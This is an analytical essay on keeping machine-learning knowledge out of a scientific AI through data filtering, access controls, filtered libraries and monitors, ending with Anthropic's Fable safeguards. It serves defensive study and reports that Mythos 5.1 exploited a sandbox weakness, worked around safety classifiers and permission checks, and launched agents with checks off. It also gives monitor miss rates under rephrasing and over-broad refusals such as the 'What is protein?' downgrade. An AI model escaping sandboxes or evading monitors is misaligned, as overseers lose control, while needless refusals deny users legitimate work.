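A model may also pick up withheld knowledge while training on other text, without deliberately trying to reinvent it. In *Connecting the Dots*, models trained on a city's distances to other places could identify the city. In the same experiments, models trained on single coin flips could roughly estimate how biased the coin was, which required combining more than a hundred examples.

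In the test most like the machine-learning case, the text had no name for what was hidden. For each short exercise, a program secretly chose one of two functions, such as subtracting one or multiplying by three, and the model had to predict the function's outputs. The text never mentioned that there were two functions. The models did poorly, but they picked the right pair from a list more often than chance. If a developer cut every mention of neural networks from physics papers, the papers would be a little like this, since the reader would see results without the method that produced them.

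Treutlein, Choi and colleagues, who ran these experiments, thought in 2024 that this kind of inference was unlikely to be dangerous yet, because their problems were simple and the results brittle. They expected it to improve with model size. Training the models on the evidence also worked better than showing it to them in a prompt. GPT-3.5 essentially failed on the city and coin tasks when it was given up to 200 of the training examples in a prompt and could not reason in writing. The inference therefore seems to have happened while training was changing the weights.

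One commenter on the work found the results unsurprising, arguing that training had only attached a new label to a concept the model already had. Another worried that the model could use each pattern it inferred to infer the next, until it had concepts that no document contained. Treutlein and colleagues replied to part of this, saying that models learned to predict their training examples much more reliably than they learned to state the underlying rule.

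The disagreement matters for machine learning because a filtered model still has concepts of optimisation, matrices and curve fitting, so attaching labels would already take it some way. Getting from these to a working idea of the transformer would take the longer chain that the second commenter describes, and nobody has shown one in an experiment. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) cites a later finding that a model can describe a behaviour that its developers are training into it. This too is a single step, but it suggests that a scientific AI might learn something about its own training just by going through it.

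### Discoveries and mistakes come together

Uzunoglu and colleagues offer a theory of how much a model can discover, given its training data. It builds on work by Kalai and Vempala, who separated facts that follow from rules, such as which of two numbers is larger, from arbitrary facts that a model must have seen, such as the year a book was published. Backpropagation clearly follows from rules, while the best step size for a particular large network is closer to an arbitrary fact. Uzunoglu and colleagues think scientific discoveries lie between the two, because the data make some unseen statements plausible without settling whether they are true.

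They call these plausible statements the frontier. Their main result limits the probability that a model gives to true statements on the frontier:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{discovery}] \le \beta\left(\hat\mu + \text{CE} + \sqrt{\frac{3\ln(3/\delta)}{N}}\right).$$

In this formula, $\beta$ is the highest chance that any frontier statement is true, $\hat\mu$ is the share of training documents whose fact appears exactly once, and CE measures how far the model's probabilities depart from the right ones. The last term allows for chance in a training set of $N$ documents, and the limit holds with probability $1 - \delta$. A large $\hat\mu$ means the data haven't exhausted the subject, because if most facts in a sample appear only once, there are probably many more that don't appear at all.

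The theory also ties discoveries to mistakes. If a model's guesses on the frontier are true with probability $\gamma$, it makes

$$\frac{\gamma}{1 - \gamma}$$

discoveries for every false statement there. At $\gamma = 0.1$, that is one discovery for nine mistakes. In machine learning, somebody has to train networks to find out which of the ten ideas is the good one. A re-deriving model would therefore spend most of its computing power on ideas that fail, as human researchers do.

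To test the theory, Uzunoglu and colleagues fine-tuned two models to propose chemical formulas for materials with given properties. They counted a discovery when a model proposed the exact formula of a material added to a public database after the training data ended. The models made more discoveries when more of the training examples came from combinations of elements that appeared only once, even when the researchers held the variety of the data fixed. Giving one model more time to reason raised its overall success, and rare examples still helped.

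The comparison across subjects is the most relevant to withholding. A model fine-tuned only on DNA sequences found far fewer new materials, and the number of rare examples in the DNA data made no difference. But when the training data also included materials, rare DNA examples generally helped. If the pattern carries over, practice at discovery in physics would help little with machine learning as long as the model has no machine-learning text, and somewhat more if a filter lets some through. This extrapolates a long way from fine-tuning on a few thousand examples, and the underlying models' pretraining data also covered all these subjects.

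A model that tries to rediscover machine learning by experiment must also recognise misleading results. *InquiTree* (Cui, 2026) turned 30 neuroscience papers into interactive exercises in which an AI agent proposes a question, designs a study, sees the outcome and decides what to do next. The exercises sometimes gave the agent a plausible but false outcome. Many models did no better than guessing when they were shown these false results separately and asked whether they were valid, and they could do even worse in the middle of a long investigation. They also scored lower on papers published after their training data ended, which suggests that part of their apparent skill came from memory.

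The best agents explored only about 35 percent of the relevant questions, and GPT-5 did slightly worse at its highest reasoning setting than at its lowest. The models in Cui's tabulated results all date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones probably do better. Carelessness also does less harm in machine learning than in neuroscience, because a small experiment takes minutes to repeat. But a bug that makes a bad method look good would still mislead an unguided model, perhaps for a long time.

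### The ideas

The named concepts look like the easiest part to rebuild. Backpropagation follows from mathematics that a scientific AI must know, residual connections are a natural guess for anyone who writes simulations, and small experiments could establish most of the rest. The failures in the tests came from models that were small or restricted to old text, so they are weak evidence about a system that can do frontier physics. A developer should probably assume that such a system could reinvent a small, usable language model if someone gave it the goal, a few chips and enough time.

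AI laboratories already have these ideas, so a model rediscovering them matters less for the pace of AI research than for Millidge and Roger's worry that a model might evade its overseers. A rough understanding of how training works might be enough for a model to do that.

### The engineering practice

Some of this layer overlaps with ordinary scientific computing. Physicists also divide a calculation among many chips, deal with rounding errors and restart a long run after a failure, and a scientific AI would know how they do it. It could use that knowledge to work out a fair amount of what an AI laboratory does.

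The rest can be learned only by seeing large training runs go wrong. A chemistry department does no such runs, and an AI company already has the experience, so the risk is greatest with an organisation that has plenty of chips but little experience, such as a national supercomputing centre. An AI that learned large-scale training from its own failed runs could be valuable to such an organisation, even if it started with no knowledge of the subject. The runs would be expensive and conspicuous, which strengthens the argument from slowness.

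### The current frontier

Recent unpublished results are the hardest to re-derive because there are always new ones. Suppose a scientific AI starts $g$ years behind the field and makes $r$ years' worth of progress each year, while the field makes one. It catches up after

$$t = \frac{g}{r - 1}$$

years. An AI that is ten years behind and works three times as fast as the field needs five years. At one and a half times the pace it needs twenty, and at the same pace it never arrives.

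The field advances with whatever help it gets from unrestricted AI systems, which start at the frontier. The restricted system might catch up somewhat, because early discoveries in a field tend to be easier than later ones, but it has no obvious way to overtake the field. Two laboratories sometimes find the same unpublished trick independently, but they usually start from the same published work, which the restricted system would lack.

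Starting without machine-learning knowledge could have one advantage. A system that has never read how people build neural networks can't copy their approach, and it might start from statistical physics instead and find a method the whole field has missed. The tests so far couldn't detect this, because they all score a model by whether it reaches an answer people already have.

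## Looking the knowledge up, and controls on access

A scientific AI doesn't need to re-derive machine learning if it can read about it. Even if its developer kept the subject out of the weights, a textbook in the prompt makes it available for the rest of the conversation.

After filtering or unlearning, a model can still use a chapter on transformers that someone puts in its prompt. The model chooses each token using a probability $p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$. Filtering and unlearning change only the weights $\theta$, and the chapter is part of the preceding text $x_{<t}$. Models learn to use information from preceding text during pretraining. Papers often define a new quantity on the first page and use it on the tenth, so a model that picks up the definition predicts the later pages better. A developer can't remove this ability from a scientific AI, because research requires reading about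 new things.

### The open-book test

O'Brien and colleagues tested how well their filtered models could answer questions when given the missing biology. They gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet the abstracts of 1,000 papers on dangerous biology and had it write 1,000 multiple-choice questions. Experts were meant to know the answers already, while non-experts were meant to find the questions hard without the abstract and trivial with it. The models took the test both with and without the abstracts. With the abstracts, the filtered and unfiltered models all did well.

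This test measures only whether a model can find an answer in a short passage. It is weak evidence of whether a model can use a manual to work out why a training run is failing, which is much harder. But the models tested were small, and a leading system would get far more out of the same text.

The researchers then added a safeguard called circuit breaking, which trains small add-on weights in several layers of the finished model. On ordinary text, the internal activations stay as they were. On dangerous biology, training pushes the new activations $M_\theta(t)$ to be at right angles to the original ones $M_0(t)$,

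$$M_\theta(t) \cdot M_0(t) \approx 0,$$

so that the later layers can't use them. Filtered models with this safeguard resisted answering correctly even when the abstract contained the answer. No combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the documents.

Circuit breaking would be a poor fit for a scientific AI. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly disabled it, and laboratories will want to fine-tune on their own data. If it did survive fine-tuning, it might also stop the AI from understanding a superconductor paper that has a few paragraphs on neural networks.

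### What a scientific AI reads at work

A developer could instead control what the AI can read. Open web search is the broadest source, and the developer could block it without stopping most of the science. The AI would lose access to suppliers' catalogues and forum answers about instruments, but a person could fetch those when needed. Blocking only machine-learning sites would achieve much less, since code repositories and general forums also cover the subject, and general chatbots on the web will explain it.

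Physicists need preprint servers. The main one sorts papers by subject, so the developer could easily block its machine-learning section. The developer would have to decide individually on papers that combine machine learning and physics, such as the superconductor search by Li and colleagues.

An AI that can open files on its computer can read about machine learning in the documentation and source code of its software. PyTorch's documentation includes tutorials on training networks, and the installed package contains source code for transformer layers, with comments that cite the original papers. The developer could prepare a reduced version of PyTorch with only linear algebra and automatic differentiation, and run learned interatomic potentials on a separate server. Most simulations could continue, but the AI could no longer retrain the potentials itself, and someone would have to rebuild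 the reduced version whenever the software changed.

The AI's own notes from earlier sessions are harder to deal with, because a project that lasts months depends on them. They can also build up knowledge that no single session contains. If the AI reads about network design one day and measures how a potential's error falls with more data on another, its notes from a hundred such sessions might contain as much as a short textbook. A developer could delete the notes when a project ends, or screen them as they are written. Screening may work less well on notes than on papers, since an AI's shorthand differs from the text that people usually train classifiers on.

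An AI doing physics doesn't need its own weights or the code that trains or runs it, so the developer can keep all of these on other machines. The difficulty is making sure the AI can't reach them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 mentions an outside tester who saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a weakness in its sandbox, the closed environment it was working in, to read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident low severity, but for a scientific AI, the files outside might be the ones its developer had withheld.

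None of these controls stops a user from pasting a chapter on transformers into the prompt. To prevent that, the developer has to check the prompts as well.

### A filtered library

The developer could replace open search with a closed library by copying the scientific literature, running a keyword screen and a classifier over it, and letting the AI search only the documents that pass.

The computing would be cheap. O'Brien and colleagues used 2,880 chip-hours for their filtering, which would cost less than $9,000 at an assumed rent of $3 per chip-hour. A library of 5 million papers with 10,000 tokens each would have about a tenth as much text as they filtered. Filtering it would cost less, but not ten times less, because a keyword screen for machine-learning terms would send a much larger share of the documents to the classifier.

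Filtering mistakes would do more harm in a library than in pretraining. Suppose 5 percent of the 5 million papers teach machine learning that the developer wants to withhold, and the filter catches 99 percent of them but also removes 1 percent of the others. The library then loses 47,500 harmless papers and still contains 2,500 that it shouldn't. A few stray documents in pretraining are only a small part of what shapes the weights, but a library's search engine puts the most relevant of the 2,500 at the top of the results, and one good survey might be all the AI needs. The library's filter therefore has to catch more than a pretraining filter would, which means losing more science.

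On the other hand, mistakes in a library are much easier to fix. The developer can delete a document and the AI won't find it in the next search, whereas deleting it from pretraining data means training again. If a researcher needs a paper that the filter removed, a reviewer can restore it, perhaps without its section on neural networks. This takes staff time and causes delay, and nobody seems to have measured either for a library of this kind.

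A library can also differ from user to user. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company that keeps its weights private could give only trusted users access to databases of dual-use knowledge. A chemist who needs to repair a potential could get the material on small networks for that job, while other sessions of the same AI would not have access to it.

### Does a good monitor make filtering unnecessary?

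To stop the model from looking up machine-learning material, and to catch users pasting in textbooks, the developer needs a monitor that can recognise machine learning in searches, files and prompts. This strengthens the objection from the debate over Wei's statement, because such a monitor could also stop an unfiltered model from helping with AI research.

The usual reply is that filters and monitors fail in different ways. A monitor can miss a request that someone has disguised or split into innocent pieces, and it does nothing once a thief runs the weights elsewhere. A filter fails when text leaks into the training data or the model infers the missing knowledge. Siddiqui and colleagues recommend using both for this reason. They consider control over the training data most important for open-weight models, because users can switch off any monitor. They consider controls on the running system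 best suited to a model that recombines harmless knowledge.

How much the combination helps depends on whether the failures coincide. Suppose that out of 1,000 requests for help with AI research, the filtered model still knows enough to answer 200, and the monitor misses 50. Leave aside for now the possibility that the AI looks up the rest. If the failures are independent, both happen on

$$1{,}000 \times 0.20 \times 0.05 = 10$$

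requests. Adding the filter has cut the number that get through from 50 to 10.

The monitor's and the filter's failures probably aren't independent, because some requests are hard for both. Code for training a language model can look much like code for fitting an interatomic potential, so the monitor may miss it, and the filter will have left similar code in the training data. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 requests are like this, and the failures are independent within those 100 and within the other 900.

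| | Look like ordinary science | Clearly AI research | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |
| Model knows enough to help | 90 | 110 | 200 |
| Monitor misses | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Both fail | 36 | about 1 | about 37 |

The filter and the monitor are each as good as before, but 37 requests now get through instead of 10. In the worst case, the model could answer all 50 requests that the monitor missed, and the filter would add nothing. A developer that used the same classifier for both jobs would move towards that case, because the classifier would miss the same text in monitoring that it had missed when filtering the training data.

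The numbers are invented, but they illustrate when filtering helps most. If someone steals the weights, all 1,000 requests get past the monitor, but the filtered model still can't answer 800 of them until the thief retrains it or gives it the documents. If the weights stay private and users' requests mostly resemble ordinary science, the filter adds little.

Repeated attempts also matter. A user can rephrase a request, and if the monitor misses each attempt with a probability of 5 percent, the chance that at least one of 20 independent attempts succeeds is

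$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 64\%.$$

Rephrasing a request doesn't put missing knowledge into a filtered model's weights, so the model still has to search for it. Even a poor monitor that misses 30 percent of machine-learning searches would miss five in a row only 0.2 percent of the time, if the misses were independent. But wording that gets past a monitor once will probably do so again, so the real chance of missing all five would be higher.

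The model itself may also get around the monitor. Anthropic reports rare cases of Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, apparently to finish the user's task. These cases, and others in which it launched other agents with permission checks turned off, together made up less than 0.01 percent of the completions Anthropic monitored. The model was also among the best Anthropic had tested at controlling what it writes in its reasoning and at completing side tasks undetected. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

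Information-flow control, which Siddiqui and colleagues describe, is a stricter way to control access and depends less on judging each request. The developer labels every document, and the system tracks which labels have influenced an output and restricts how that output can be used. For example, an AI that had opened a machine-learning paper during a session could still answer a chemist's question, but couldn't start a training run or save anything to its permanent notes. Such rules can give firm guarantees, whereas a classifier gives only probabilities. But they need reliable labels, and tracing the influence of each document can take more computation than generating the answer. A developer could avoid this tracing by restricting the whole session as soon as the AI opens a document labelled as machine learning.

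A monitor can't replace filtering under this method, because the system can track machine-learning knowledge that arrives in a document but not knowledge already in the weights, which has no label.

### Anthropic's limits on AI research requests

Anthropic's limits on Claude Fable's help with AI research are the clearest example of controlling access without removing knowledge. The company hid the restriction when it released Fable 5 in June 2026. According to the original text quoted in *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*, Fable would become less effective without any notice to the user or switch to another model. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03 percent of traffic. Critics objected that a tool should either do what they ask or openly refuse.

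Anthropic apologised the day after the release and made the restriction visible. In the statement that Willison quotes, the company explained that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, and building a robust one takes time. A hidden safeguard can be narrower and cause very few false alarms. But a hidden restriction would be especially damaging in a scientific AI, because a chemist who got a bad answer about a learned potential couldn't tell whether the problem was hard or the restriction had made the answer worse.

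Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 describes the revised version. Classifiers flag requests for work such as building pretraining pipelines, designing AI chips or setting up the infrastructure to train a model across many machines. In Anthropic's apps, a flagged request goes to a less capable Opus model, and the user sees a notice. Developers who use Fable through its API get a refusal with a reason, unless they have arranged for another model to take over. Anthropic says it worries about accelerating other companies that may lack adequate safeguards, but is uncertain how serious the risk is.

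According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the checks cover the model's memory, web search results, files and material from connected services, as well as the user's words. These are most of the channels that a scientific AI's developer would have to watch. Anthropic describes its target as a narrow set of tasks in large-scale engineering practice and says the classifiers should leave the vast majority of AI research alone. A monitor meant to keep a scientific AI from learning what a transformer is would have to flag far more text.

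Anthropic has published no error rates for this safeguard. The 0.03 percent figure was an estimate of how much traffic the hidden version would affect, so it doesn't show how many of those requests were harmless or how many harmful ones the safeguard missed. At launch, Anthropic put coverage ahead of precision, but by September 2026 it counted AI development among the categories with its lowest false-positive rates, without giving numbers. It also charges for refused requests in these categories to disrupt coordinated attacks on the safeguards, which makes trying 20 different wordings more expensive.

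Users' complaints give only a rough idea of the filters' mistakes. Futurism's *Anthropic Was So Concerned About Its New Mythos-Based Model's Power* quotes the research firm SemiAnalysis, which said the filters were catching its work on running models on GPUs. O'Brien had a similar experience with infrastructure work. It is hard to say whether either case was a mistake, because using chips efficiently is close to what Anthropic wants to restrict.

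Fable's biology safeguards are a better guide to what broad monitoring would do to a scientific AI. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that asking Fable "What is protein?" in the week of its release triggered a downgrade to Opus. Anthropic soon fixed that case and has since updated the biology classifier. But Anthropic says Fable still downgrades requests on virology, toxicology and molecular design, and isn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. The company plans to give vetted researchers access. An equally broad monitor for machine-learning requests would interrupt much of computational materials science.

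Removing the knowledge would have been far less flexible. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights, so Anthropic can offer a restricted model to the public and a less restricted one to trusted partners after a single training run. It could also change the AI-development safeguard within days, whereas changing a pretraining filter would have required training another model. But anyone who stole Fable's weights would get everything that the classifiers block.

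The fallback also makes the restriction milder than removal. Opus knows machine learning too, so when Fable hands over a request, the user loses only the difference in ability between the two models. A false alarm does little harm to a scientist, but an AI laboratory still gets capable help. A developer could combine the approaches by filtering the scientific AI's training data and having a closely monitored, unrestricted model handle requests to repair a broken potential. A chemist would then get the repair without the scientific AI having to learn how to do it.
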